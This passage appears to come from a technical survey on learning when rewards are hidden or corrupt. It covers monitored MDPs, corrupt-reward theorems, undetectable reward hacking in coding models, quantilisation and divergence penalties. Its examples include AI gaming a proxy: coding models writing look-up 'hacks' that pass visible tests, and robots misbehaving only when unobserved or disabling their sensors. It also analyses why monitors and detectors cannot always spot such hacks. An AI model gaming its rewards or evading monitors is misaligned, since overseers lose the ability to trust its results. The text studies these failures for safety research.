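Common exploration methods never choose to observe the reward when doing so carries a penalty c. An optimistic agent assigns high values to uncertain actions and then acts as if those values were known, so it has no reason to observe its rewards. Methods that learn the value of each action from experience have a similar problem, because taking an action and observing its reward always yields c less than taking the action alone.

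Schulze and Evans have the agent plan by simulating many possible futures. A simulated observation looks worthwhile only if the simulated agent later uses it, so their algorithm, BAMCP++, lets that agent learn during the simulation. They tested it on a choice between two actions with success rates of 20% and 80%, where each observation of the reward subtracted 0.5 from the score. With more than 15 rounds, it came close to the best possible score minus the deduction for three observations. The approach did not scale well. In a ten-state problem with 50 episodes, BAMCP++ scored 32.9, while a simple rule of observing the reward the first few times each action is taken scored 42.9.

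### Adding a monitor to the environment

Real agents often can't observe their reward on demand. The person who could judge the work may be out, or the sensor may cover only one room. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover such cases. In a Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A monitored Markov decision process combines two of these.

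One process is the environment, whose states and actions produce the true reward R. The other is the monitor, which has states such as on and off, actions such as asking for feedback, and its own, usually negative, reward. At each step the agent chooses an action for both, and the monitor then shows it either R or the blank symbol ⊥. The agent's actions in the environment can also change the monitor's state, as when a robot walks into a room with a camera. The agent aims to maximise the discounted sum of both rewards, whether or not it sees them. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which asking always reveals R immediately.

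These papers call what the monitor displays the "proxy reward". The theory assumes a *truthful* monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing, so this proxy is never wrong, unlike the visible tests in the coding example.

Parisi and colleagues use the example of a household robot whose owner is sometimes away. Spilling water is just as bad when nobody sees it. If a spill normally earned −1 and the robot treated missing rewards as zeros, it could avoid the penalty by spilling only when unobserved, or by breaking the sensor.

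Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, compared ways of handling unseen rewards with a simulated plant-watering robot. The robot received a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and a penalty of 0.2 whenever it chose to check its reward. An agent that treated unseen rewards as zeros never stopped checking, probably because watering appeared to earn nothing unless it checked. Another agent discarded the unseen rewards and learned to check every time it watered. A third trained a model on the rewards it had seen and used it to predict the rest. This agent soon stopped checking and still watered the plants correctly.

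### Why optimism never presses the button

Learning a reward model requires observations of the reward, which ordinary exploration may not provide. The opening section's corridor with two coins and a button shows why. Suppose the small coin, worth 0.1, is one step to the left, the large coin, worth 1, is five steps to the right, and the discount factor is 0.9. An optimistic agent starts by assuming that each coin is worth 1.

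Optimism works well when the agent can see its rewards. It takes the nearer coin, on the left, sees 0.1, lowers its estimate and goes right the next time. If it can see the coins' values only after pressing the button, which reduces its reward, it again takes the left coin but doesn't see the value, so its estimate stays at 1. The left coin still appears to be worth 1 and the right coin 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, while pressing the button appears only to reduce the agent's reward. The agent therefore goes left forever, earning 0.1 per episode when it could earn about 0.66.

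Parisi and colleagues solve this in "Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards" by separating exploration from the pursuit of reward. Their method, Directed-E², finds the state-action pair the agent has tried least. If the logarithm of the elapsed time, divided by the number of tries, exceeds a threshold, the agent goes there by the quickest route it knows. Otherwise it takes the action that currently looks best. With a threshold of 1, for example, the agent would have tried each pair about nine times by step 10,000. It presses the button simply because it hasn't done so often enough. In tests on small grids, this was the only method that found the best policy in most runs for every kind of monitor. But it explores irrelevant parts of the grid as much as important ones, and its guarantee requires that the agent can eventually see every reward.

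### Rewards that stay hidden

Some rewards may stay hidden no matter how much the agent explores. Two versions of a problem are indistinguishable if they differ only in rewards that the monitor never shows. Parisi and colleagues call a problem *solvable* if one policy is best in every version that the agent can't tell apart, and *unsolvable* otherwise. An unsolvable problem is *hopeless* if every policy is best in some version, as when the monitor never shows any reward. An agent can sometimes solve a problem without seeing every reward, because a hidden reward on a forced step doesn't affect what the agent should do.

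*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an unsolvable problem in which an agent has three actions. Going right leads to a snake, and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never see which, and no policy is best in both cases.

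In such cases, the goal is the *minimax-optimal policy*, the best policy for the version of the problem where every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value, r_min. Here, an agent following that policy assumes that left leads to the snake and goes up for the gold. In a solvable problem where every reward is sometimes visible, only one version remains, so the minimax-optimal policy is the optimal one.

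How much reward this caution gives up depends on the stakes. In the paper's experiments, a snake gives a reward of −10, the gold 0.1 and the chest 1. If the chest is on the left with probability p, going left earns p − 10(1 − p) on average, which is more than the gold only if p is above about 92%. Avoiding the left is therefore sensible for an agent with real doubts. But the minimax policy ignores evidence about which version is more likely, so it avoids the left even when p is 99% and going left would earn 0.89 on average.

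### How Monitored MBIE-EB explores

Kazemipour and colleagues developed an algorithm that approaches the minimax-optimal policy without knowing in advance which rewards are hidden. It builds on model-based interval estimation with an exploration bonus (MBIE-EB), an older method for ordinary decision processes. MBIE-EB records how often each action leads to each state and what it earns. It then plans as if each action earned

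average observed reward + β/√N,

where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action. With β = 1, the bonus is 0.5 after 4 tries and 0.1 after 100. The agent tries uncertain actions until the bonus becomes too small to matter.

*Monitored MBIE-EB* makes three changes. The first splits the bonus into separate parts for the environment's rewards, the monitor's rewards and the way states change. For environment rewards, N counts only the times the agent saw the reward, so an agent that has taken an action 1,000 times without ever seeing its reward is still as uncertain about that reward as when it began.

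This change alone would make the agent keep seeking hidden rewards forever, because their bonus never shrinks. The algorithm therefore assumes that any environment reward it has never seen equals r_min. Once it has seen a reward, it goes back to estimating that reward as the observed average plus a bonus. In the snake example, the agent stops going left.

But this pessimism also discourages the agent from looking at rewards it could see if it tried. The third change is a separate set of episodes devoted to observation, in which the agent ignores the task and collects points for seeing rewards it has never seen. If it has tried an action N times and seen only blanks, the main part of its score is

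1 − e^(−b/N),

an upper estimate of the chance that another try would reveal the reward. The constant b sets the level of confidence. With b = 3, the estimate is 95% after one failed attempt, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. The agent keeps checking actions whose rewards might still be visible but gradually gives up on those that have shown nothing. In the experiments, the number of observation episodes grew only with the logarithm of the total, so they became an ever smaller share of training.

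The agent presses the button during an observation episode because that is the only way to score points for seeing the coins. Afterwards it knows what both coins are worth, and in its task episodes it collects the large one without incurring the monitoring penalty.

### What the guarantee covers

Monitored MBIE-EB was the first algorithm for this setting with a bound on how long learning takes. With suitable settings and probability at least 1 − δ, its policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value at all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that number is at most

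|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ).

|S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and joint actions, H is the longest possible episode, and γ is the discount factor. The new quantity is ρ, the smallest non-zero probability with which the monitor reveals a reward. If a reward is visible once in a million attempts instead of every time, the bound becomes a million times larger. Kazemipour and colleagues also prove, for a simpler one-step setting, that no algorithm can substantially improve on this dependence. Clever exploration can bring the agent to a rarely working monitor more often, but it can't make the monitor reveal more.

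The other factors are also large. Halving ε multiplies the bound by eight, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100,000. The settings the theorem requires are impractical, partly because they put all the observation episodes at the start. In the experiments, the team instead mixed the two kinds of episode and tuned the settings by hand for each environment, so they did not test the exact version in the theorem.

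### How it performed

The main test of hidden rewards was a small grid called Bottleneck. The reward was 1 for the chest, 0.1 for gold, and −10 for the snake and for several cells whose rewards were always hidden. The agent could switch the monitor on and off with a button and lost 0.2 for every step with the monitor on. Monitored MBIE-EB found the minimax-optimal policy, even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time. Directed-E² kept entering the hidden-reward cells because it gave them random starting values that no observation ever corrected. Monitored MBIE-EB needed about 30% fewer steps when it started with a model of how the monitor worked.

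The comparison was partly unfair to Directed-E², as Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge. That method would eventually reach the minimax-optimal policy if it started with pessimistic values. They also tested this version, and their own algorithm still did better. A more basic limitation is that the hidden cells had the worst possible reward, so pessimism was correct by design. The test could not show how much reward an agent loses by being pessimistic when a hidden option is good.

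Monitored MBIE-EB beat Directed-E² in 43 of 48 other combinations of environment and monitor, and performed about the same in the remaining five. These combinations came from earlier work by Parisi and colleagues, in which every reward was visible under some circumstances. The results are good evidence that the algorithm explores efficiently, but they don't test its pessimism about permanently hidden rewards. The environments are also all small enough for the agent to keep a separate count for every state and action, which a language model writing programs could not do.

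### Guessing hidden rewards from visible ones

The plant-watering robot is a step towards larger problems. Its ten-by-ten room has more than 10¹⁸ possible states, so Mohammedalamen and Bowling used neural networks instead of tables. In one experiment, the robot could see its reward only in the left half of the room, but it learned to water plants about equally well in both halves.

Formally, this problem is unsolvable, because nothing the robot saw ruled out that watering on the right was harmful. The network succeeded because it made similar predictions for similar-looking plants, which was correct in this room. The result is consistent with the theory, which allows hidden rewards to take any value, and it shows that a well-chosen assumption about similarity can help a lot.

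The same assumption failed when Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti in the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, and the robot's input distinguished cacti from other plants, but the robot still watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. In a revised version published in *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) add a formal definition of this failure, which they call *overgeneralisation*.

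They use a milder form of pessimism. They train 500 reward models from different random starting points, so that the models' predictions tend to be similar for familiar plants and to differ for unfamiliar ones. At each planning step they draw N of these models and improve the policy against the average of the k models that assign it the lowest reward. A small k makes the agent cautious, while setting k equal to N produces ordinary behaviour.

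In the test, the monitored half of a room contained ordinary plants and cacti, and the other half also contained unfamiliar plants. The robot with a single reward model watered one unfamiliar type about 4 times per episode, more often than it watered the ordinary plants in the monitored half. The cautious policies watered that unfamiliar type about a fifth as often, and watered the ordinary plants 16–30% more often than the single-model robot. Unlike the minimax policy, they could still act on hidden rewards when the situation looked familiar.

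This is encouraging, but the robot had already seen that watering some plants is harmful. The cactus experiment was harder because every plant in the monitored half benefited from water. Five hundred models trained only on those plants might all have predicted that cacti need water too, and disagreement between models can't reveal an error they all share.

### The cost of exploring and the need for a truthful monitor

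Like audits, these methods depend on the observed rewards always being correct. If the monitor showed a false reward, the agent's exploration bonus would still shrink, and further visits would make the agent more confident in the false value.

An agent can also do the harm it is supposed to learn to avoid while it explores. In active reinforcement learning as Krueger and colleagues define it, the agent can see the reward only for the action it has just taken. During observation episodes, a Monitored MBIE-EB agent seeks out actions whose rewards it hasn't seen, including bad ones. If the monitor reveals rewards 5% of the time, the agent needs an average of 20 visits to see the snake's reward once. Each visit gives a reward of -10, so the agent loses an average of 200 to make that one observation, while the chest gives a reward of only 1.

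The theorem allows these losses. It limits the number of steps on which the policy is substantially worse than the minimax-optimal one, but the only limit on the damage at each of those steps is the assumed range of rewards. This doesn't matter in a simulated grid, because the next episode starts over. A robot that could ask a mentor before acting might learn about the snake without going near it.

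## What can be learned when the true objective is never observed?

Every reward an agent sees is reliable if its monitor is truthful, but a coding model trained only on visible tests has no such guarantee. Whether the model or its designers can still learn anything about R depends on what they can assume about how R̂ differs from R.

### Corrupt rewards and mirrored worlds

Everitt and colleagues model the problem as a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent sees

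R̂(s) = c_s(R(s)),

where c_s is a *corruption function* that can differ from state to state. In a state with an honest reward, c_s changes nothing. One of their examples is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. There, c_s turns every true reward into 1. Unlike ordinary noise, this error is the same on every visit.

Suppose the robot can spend its time in the shower or baking cakes in the kitchen. It observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These rewards may both be true, or they may both be false, with true rewards of 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. If the robot spends a share x of its time in the shower, its average regret is 1 − x in the first case and x in the second, so its worst-case regret is at least 1/2 for any x. Choosing a room by coin toss achieves exactly 1/2 in both cases, so no amount of learning can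 guarantee lower regret.

The *no-free-lunch theorem* of Everitt and colleagues extends this to any number of states. The proof pairs every world with a mirrored one:

1. Take any true reward R and any corruption functions c_s. In the mirrored world, the true reward is 1 − R(s), and the corruption functions turn x into c_s(1 − x).
2. The agent in the mirrored world sees c_s(1 − (1 − R(s))), which equals c_s(R(s)). This is what it sees in the original world, so any policy behaves the same way in both.
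3. At every step, the two true rewards add up to 1. A policy that collects a total of G over t steps in the original world therefore collects t − G in the mirrored one.
4. Let M be the highest total that any policy can collect in the original world, and m the lowest. The policy that does worst in the original world does best in the mirrored one, where it collects t − m.
5. The agent's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirrored one. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

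For example, suppose the true rewards per step are 0.3 in the shower and 0.9 in the kitchen. Ten steps in the kitchen earn 9, the most possible. In the mirrored world, the same ten steps earn 1, while ten steps in the shower would earn 7.

M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Applying the argument to the world where this gap is largest proves that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy can have in any world.

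The theorem assumes that every reward function and every corruption function is possible. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because under that assumption R̂ has no connection to R. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that any proposed remedy must specify how the two are connected.

### When only two states are corrupt

In the shower and the boat race, the observed reward R̂ is high and the true reward R is zero, so we can't assume that the two always differ by only a small amount. Everitt and colleagues instead limit how many states can be corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high true rewards are common enough that at least half of the states under suspicion have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

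They then consider an agent that knows all of this. It assigns prior probabilities to the possible worlds, treats the observed rewards as evidence, and chooses the policy with the highest expected true reward. It would leave the shower if it concluded that the sensor was wrong there, even if the reading there was high.

Suppose ten states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two of them are corrupt. After visiting them all, the agent settles in the one it considers best given its prior, say the one that shows 1. The agent would see the same ten readings in a world where that state is really worth 0.1 and the state that shows 0.1 is really worth 1. That world has only two corrupt states, and high rewards are as common as before. There, the agent settles in the same state and earns 0.1 per step when it could earn 1.

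With n suspect states, the average regret in the bad world is 1 − 1/n, which grows with n. An agent that maximises the observed reward does equally badly. A more suspicious prior doesn't help either. If it led the agent to settle in the state that shows 0.8, that state would be worth only 0.1 in some possible world. The result holds for nearly all priors, except those that leave the agent with no single preferred state.

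Observing the reward again doesn't help the agent, because it sees each state's reward only from inside that state. If it could also observe the shower's reward from several other rooms, the readings could conflict.

This second theorem is less bleak than the number makes it look. The agent's policy is the best available on average under its own prior, and an agent with a well-informed prior may rarely meet the bad world. But the theorem does show that reasoning about corruption is only as safe as the agent's prior, since the agent can never correct a mistaken prior from the readings.

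### Exchanging the labels of correct programs and hacks

Moya and colleagues apply the argument to language models trained on a verifier's verdicts. They assume that the verifier stays fixed and accepts every correct output, so every accepted output is either correct or a hack. They also assume access to a training record that contains every problem, output and verdict, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients, but no other information about correctness.

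Consider again the coding model whose accepted programs rise from 50 to 75 in every 100 during training. The original labels made this a case of reward hacking, but other labels fit the same record:

| Per 100 outputs, before → after training | Original labels | Labels exchanged | No hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 50 → 75 | 50 → 75 | 50 → 75 |
| Correct | 40 → 30 | 10 → 45 | 50 → 75 |
| Hacks | 10 → 45 | 40 → 30 | 0 → 0 |

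The middle column swaps the labels "correct" and "hack" among accepted programs. Rejected programs stay wrong, so the new true reward is R̂ − R. Under the swapped labels, the same training run more than quadruples the number of problems the model solves.

The records are identical because training never uses the correctness labels. Both runs start from the same model. With the same random choices, the model writes the same programs, the verifier returns the same verdicts, and the update is the same. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the two runs never diverge. The three results of Moya and colleagues follow from this.

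The first result is that no one can tell from the record alone whether there are any hacks. A detector that uses only the record behaves the same under the original labels as it would if every accepted program were correct. If it raises the alarm 90% of the time when 45 outputs in 100 are hacks, it also does so 90% of the time when none are.

If the designers learn from another source that hacks exist, they can rule out the last column but not the exchange, because both remaining labellings contain hacks. For any accepted program, the detector gives the same answer under both labellings, and one of those answers is wrong. Its error probabilities under the two labellings add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Therefore, no detector is guaranteed to identify which accepted programs are hacks.

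Reducing hacks might not require identifying each one, so Moya and colleagues also consider a controller that adjusts every training update. It must make hacks less likely without making correct outputs less likely. But making one group of accepted programs rarer reduces hacks under one labelling and correct programs under the other. No controller that relies on the record alone can guarantee success under both labellings, even at the start of training. Random choices do not help, because they carry no information about which labelling is true.

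Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier does not change this. Dropping the assumption that the verifier accepts every correct output does not help either, because more labellings then fit the record. An audit does help, and projected audit correction builds on this. If an audit shows that a look-up program is a hack, it rules out the fully exchanged labels, but it does not settle whether the program that starts its running maximum at zero is correct.

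### Inferring preferences from people of unknown rationality

Human behaviour is a similarly ambiguous source of the missing information. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat a person as a combination of a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns what the person wants into what the person does and includes all their biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

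Suppose an expert reviewer approves most correct programs and rejects most faulty ones, but is too lenient with long ones. The obvious explanation is that the reviewer wants correct programs and has a weakness for long ones. At least three others predict exactly the same decisions:

- The reviewer wants faulty programs but always acts against this wish. The reward is −R, and the planner reverses whatever reward it receives.
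- The reviewer wants nothing and follows a fixed habit. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it.
- The reviewer wants to make precisely the decisions that he or she makes. The reward is 1 for each of those decisions and 0 for any other, and the planner is perfectly rational.

Any reward function fits the reviewer's behaviour if the planner ignores the reward. The true reward could then be anything, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies here too, and an agent that tries to serve the reviewer has a worst-case regret at least half the highest possible. Some other ambiguities in inferring rewards disappear when an observer sees a rational person act in enough different environments, but this one remains even if the observer can predict everything the person would do.

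Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, does not work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the reviewer who secretly wants faulty programs is about as simple an explanation as the one who wants correct ones. The habit explanation and the perfectly rational one are both close to the simplest possible, because they contain little beyond the policy itself, which every explanation has to reproduce.

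They also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than these, because it has to specify each bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. The formal results also depend on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could design a language that makes any chosen explanation the shortest.

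People constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, or beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. Methods that repair a reward from human comparisons make such an assumption when they use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people are more likely to choose the option with the higher reward. Under the reverse assumption, every comparison would be evidence for the opposite reward.

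### What the theorems leave open

These results concern guarantees over very broad classes of worlds. Moya and colleagues state that theirs do not imply that every detector fails on every task. When the task is to return the largest number in a list, exchanging the labels would make the look-up program correct and the proper solution wrong. Anyone who reads the problem description can rule that out, and so can a detector that uses it.

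Knowing the task does not always show which programs are hacks. Suppose the description does not mention empty lists, and one program returns 0 for an empty list while another stops with an error message. Both pass the three visible tests, but only one does what the designers want. Neither the training record nor the description shows which, so the exchange remains possible for these two programs. Knowing how common hacks are doesn't identify them either. If the designers knew that exactly 10 of the first 100 programs were hacks, they could rule out the full exchange, which would make the number of hacks 40, but they still wouldn't know which 10 were hacks.

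Excluding the mirrored worlds also doesn't guarantee that training can be repaired. Moya and colleagues point out that someone must still show the available updates can reduce hacks while preserving correct outputs.

When a method appears to work without ground truth, some assumption excludes these worlds. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) lowers the weight of a reward where several value estimates disagree or where human annotators disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents and says the method needs no access to true rewards. Singha assumes that the average size of the proxy's error is at most an increasing function of the two kinds of disagreement. This is plausible for errors that come from scarce data, but much less so for the boat race, where an agent that had circled the lagoon thousands of times could predict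 its score there very confidently.

### Quantilisation

Designers who cannot find the errors in a proxy can still optimise it less. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed *quantilisation* for this purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without considering whether its trades cause a crash.

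A quantiliser considers the actions that a reference policy might take, ranks them by proxy reward, keeps the top share α, and picks from these at random, in proportion to how often the reference policy would take them. With α = 1 it imitates the reference policy, and as α approaches zero it becomes an ordinary optimiser over the actions that the reference policy might take. No action becomes more than 1/α times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the expected amount of any kind of harm rises by at most the same factor, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

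Suppose 40 of every 100 programs from the reference policy are correct, 10 are look-up programs, and 50 fail the visible tests. The proxy also includes a bonus for speed, and the look-up programs run fastest, so they rank first.

| Share kept (α) | Correct | Hacks | Most hacks the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

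Keeping the top half doubles the number of correct programs, but keeping the top tenth leaves only hacks. The average proxy reward rises with each row down the table, so a designer who sees only R̂ cannot tell that 0.5 was the best of the four choices.

The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* gives a good argument for quantilising over other forms of caution. It recounts Taylor's proof that quantilising gets the most proxy reward for a given limit on how much more likely any action may become than under the reference policy. The limit is valuable only if the reference policy does little harm, because it guarantees only that expected harm is at most a fixed multiple of the reference policy's.

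Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to states with corrupt rewards. Their agent visits every state, picks one at random from those that show a reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose at most k of the n states are corrupt and the environment is easy in the sense described earlier. With δ = 1 − √(k/n), the average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(k/n))².

With two corrupt states in 2,000, the threshold δ is about 0.97. In the worst case, about 63 states reach it and two of those are worthless, so the agent has roughly a 3% chance of choosing badly. Its average regret is at most about 0.06, while the agent that reasons about corruption could have a regret of 0.9995 under the same conditions. Choosing at random helps because the bad world is one where the particular state the agent will settle in is corrupt, and an agent that chooses at random might settle in any of 63 states.

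The guarantee weakens quickly when good states are scarce. Everitt and colleagues tested agents in a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, earned an average true reward of 0.03 or less, however many goals there were. Quantilisers earned between 0.67 and 0.77 with four goals, depending on the threshold, but only between 0.05 and 0.38 with one goal, where the threshold from the formula did worst. Results also varied widely between runs, as one would expect when a single random choice decides where the agent stays.

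Other kinds of randomness can fail completely. Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to a good state. An agent that occasionally acts at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, whereas a quantiliser that chooses between the two states has an even chance of reaching the good one. For longer tasks, Everitt and colleagues therefore choose among policies that draw their rewards from different states. They give a bound for this method but consider the method impractical because the agent would have to evaluate every policy. The bound can also be weak when the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states.

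### Penalising departures from a reference policy

A penalty can limit optimisation more gradually. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives one from a precise version of Laidlaw's definition of reward hacking. Under this version, R̂ and R must have a positive correlation r across the states and actions that a reference policy visits, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for R̂ earns less true reward than the reference policy.

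They measure how far a new policy has moved by comparing *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time that it spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. The distance between two occupancy measures is the *chi-squared divergence*, χ². It equals the coefficient C that limited how far a proxy's measured error could grow during training, minus 1, so it is zero for the reference policy and grows rapidly when a policy often does things that the reference policy rarely did. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

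gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Each gain is measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The theorem requires that the new policy only do things the reference policy has some chance of doing.

The coding model shows how this works. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's programs are look-up programs, 49% are correct and 50% fail. The correlation between passing the visible tests and being correct is then 0.98. Two different policies could raise the pass rate to 100%:

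| | Reference policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the visible tests | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct | 49% | 98% | 40% |
| Look-up programs | 1% | 2% | 60% |
| χ² | 0 | 1 | 35 |
| Correct programs guaranteed by the theorem | – | 90% | 40% |

Policies A and B have the same proxy reward but differ in χ². The theorem guarantees that about 90% of A's programs are correct, without any audit of them. For B, it guarantees only 40%, which is B's actual rate and lower than the reference policy's. Training on the proxy reward minus a suitable constant times √χ² would therefore favour A. The theory sets that constant at √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

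Developers of language models usually penalise the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the new and old policies' actions. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is than the old one to choose an action, averaged over the new policy's choices. It increases less than χ² when the policy changes are extreme. Policy A has a KL divergence of 0.7 and a χ² of 1, while policy B has a KL divergence of 2.4 and a χ² of 35.

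Penalising differences from the reference policy's individual actions can also miss harm that builds up over time. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The two policies' occupancy measures reflect this difference because they include glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities alone cannot, in general, provide a guarantee like theirs.

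They estimated occupancy divergences with a neural network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. In three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues had used to study reward hacking, the true rewards were as follows, with the traffic and insulin figures in thousands:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
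| Proxy with χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the occupancy penalty also improved on the reference policy in all three tasks. In the insulin task, the occupancy penalty achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward would have. In the pandemic task, it achieved only about a tenth, because a policy that stays close to a mediocre reference policy can't improve on it much.

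These figures overstate how well the method works for anyone who never observes R. Each is the result for the best of several penalty strengths, and finding the best one requires measuring the true reward. Occupancy penalties performed well over a wider range of strengths than action penalties, so choosing a strength without observing R is less risky with them. The strength can instead be calculated from the theory, but that requires r, which has to be assumed unless there are true reward labels on the reference policy's behaviour to estimate it from.

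### Why less optimisation does not locate the error

Even a correct value of r doesn't identify which outputs are wrong. Suppose the look-up programs in the last coding example were correct, and the hacks were a different 1% of the reference policy's output. The correlation would still be 0.98 and policy B would still have a χ² of 35, so the penalty would discourage B just as strongly, even though more than 99% of B's programs would now be correct. The penalty doesn't distinguish a new hack from a new discovery if the reference policy rarely produced either. Quantilisation has the same limitation, since it caps the probability of every action, whether or not the action is good.

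Moya and colleagues quantify this for the KL penalty. If K is the trained policy's divergence from the reference policy, the two policies' hack rates can differ by at most √(K/2). In their idealised version of training, if training starts at the reference policy, K is at most the rise in the verifier's acceptance rate divided by the strength of the penalty. If the acceptance rate starts at 50% and the penalty's strength is 10, K can't exceed 0.05, and the hack rate can move by at most about 16 percentage points. A model that starts with 10% hacks could therefore end with anywhere from none to about 26%. The penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction, because it depends only on the two policies and stays the same if the labels are exchanged.

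Pulling a policy back towards its reference can even do harm. Moya and colleagues give an example in which a verifier accepts two answers to a problem, one correct and one wrong, and a penalty pulls the policy towards the reference policy's preference between them. If the current policy prefers the correct answer more strongly than the reference policy did, the penalty moves probability back to the wrong one. Correctness falls, but the reward stays the same, since the verifier accepts both.

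## Can agreement, judges or partly informed people replace the ground truth?

Staying close to a reference policy limits the damage from a bad proxy but adds no evidence about the true objective. A second observation of the same reward might add some, for example if the household robot could read the shower's reward from a room where its sensor works. Such cross-checks can replace the ground truth only if the observers don't all make the same mistake.

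### Observing a state from elsewhere

Everitt and colleagues call this arrangement *decoupled feedback*. In each state s, the agent receives a reward reading for a randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from s. The reading is blank if s′ isn't visible from s. For example, a supervisor might carefully evaluate a situation the agent is not currently in.

The main assumption is that whether a reward reading is corrupt depends on the state the agent is in, not the state it observes. For example, a sensor that gets wet in the shower garbles every reading the agent makes there, but the agent can still read the shower's reward correctly from the hall. Suppose at most q states give corrupt readings. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if each state is visible either from at least one state known to be safe or from more than 2q states.

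A safe observer settles the matter alone. Without one, the agent takes a majority vote. At most q of the observers are wrong, so at least q + 1 report the true reward. They all report the same number, so they outvote the rest. Here is a case with three rooms and q = 1, in which only the kitchen has a true reward of 1:

| Reading made in | Shower's reward | Kitchen's reward | Hall's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
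| Shower (corrupt) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hall | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Fewer observers can be enough if they happen to agree. In the paper's example, there are two states and at most one is corrupt, so a vote would need three observers to be certain to work. But the two states, acting as observers, both give the first state a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. The agent can trust these rewards because any other true reward would mean that both observers were corrupt, which it knows is impossible. If the two had disagreed, it could not have told which was wrong. An ordinary agent, which sees each state's reward only from inside that state, would also observe 0 and 1, but either observation could be false, so three of the four possible reward functions would still fit.

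Under the theorem's conditions, the average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward falls to zero, whereas without decoupled feedback its regret could be close to the worst possible. The proof gives only a loose upper bound on the learning time of 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³ steps, where |A| is the number of actions, |S| is the number of states, and D is the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart. With ten states, four actions and D = 5, that is about 20 billion steps. The proof uses an agent that explores at random, and a better explorer would need far fewer.

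Everitt and colleagues consider the assumption natural for faulty sensors but less suitable for irrational supervisors or biased evaluations. If every observer can be wrong in the same way, the no-free-lunch theorem applies again.

### When the observers share an error

Suppose nine reviewers each judge 80% of programs correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all nine learned from the same faulty manual and misjudge the same fifth of programs, the majority is right 80% of the time, and adding reviewers with the same training would not help. In the theorem's terms, q is nine on those programs, so a reliable vote would need at least ten other reviewers who judge them correctly.

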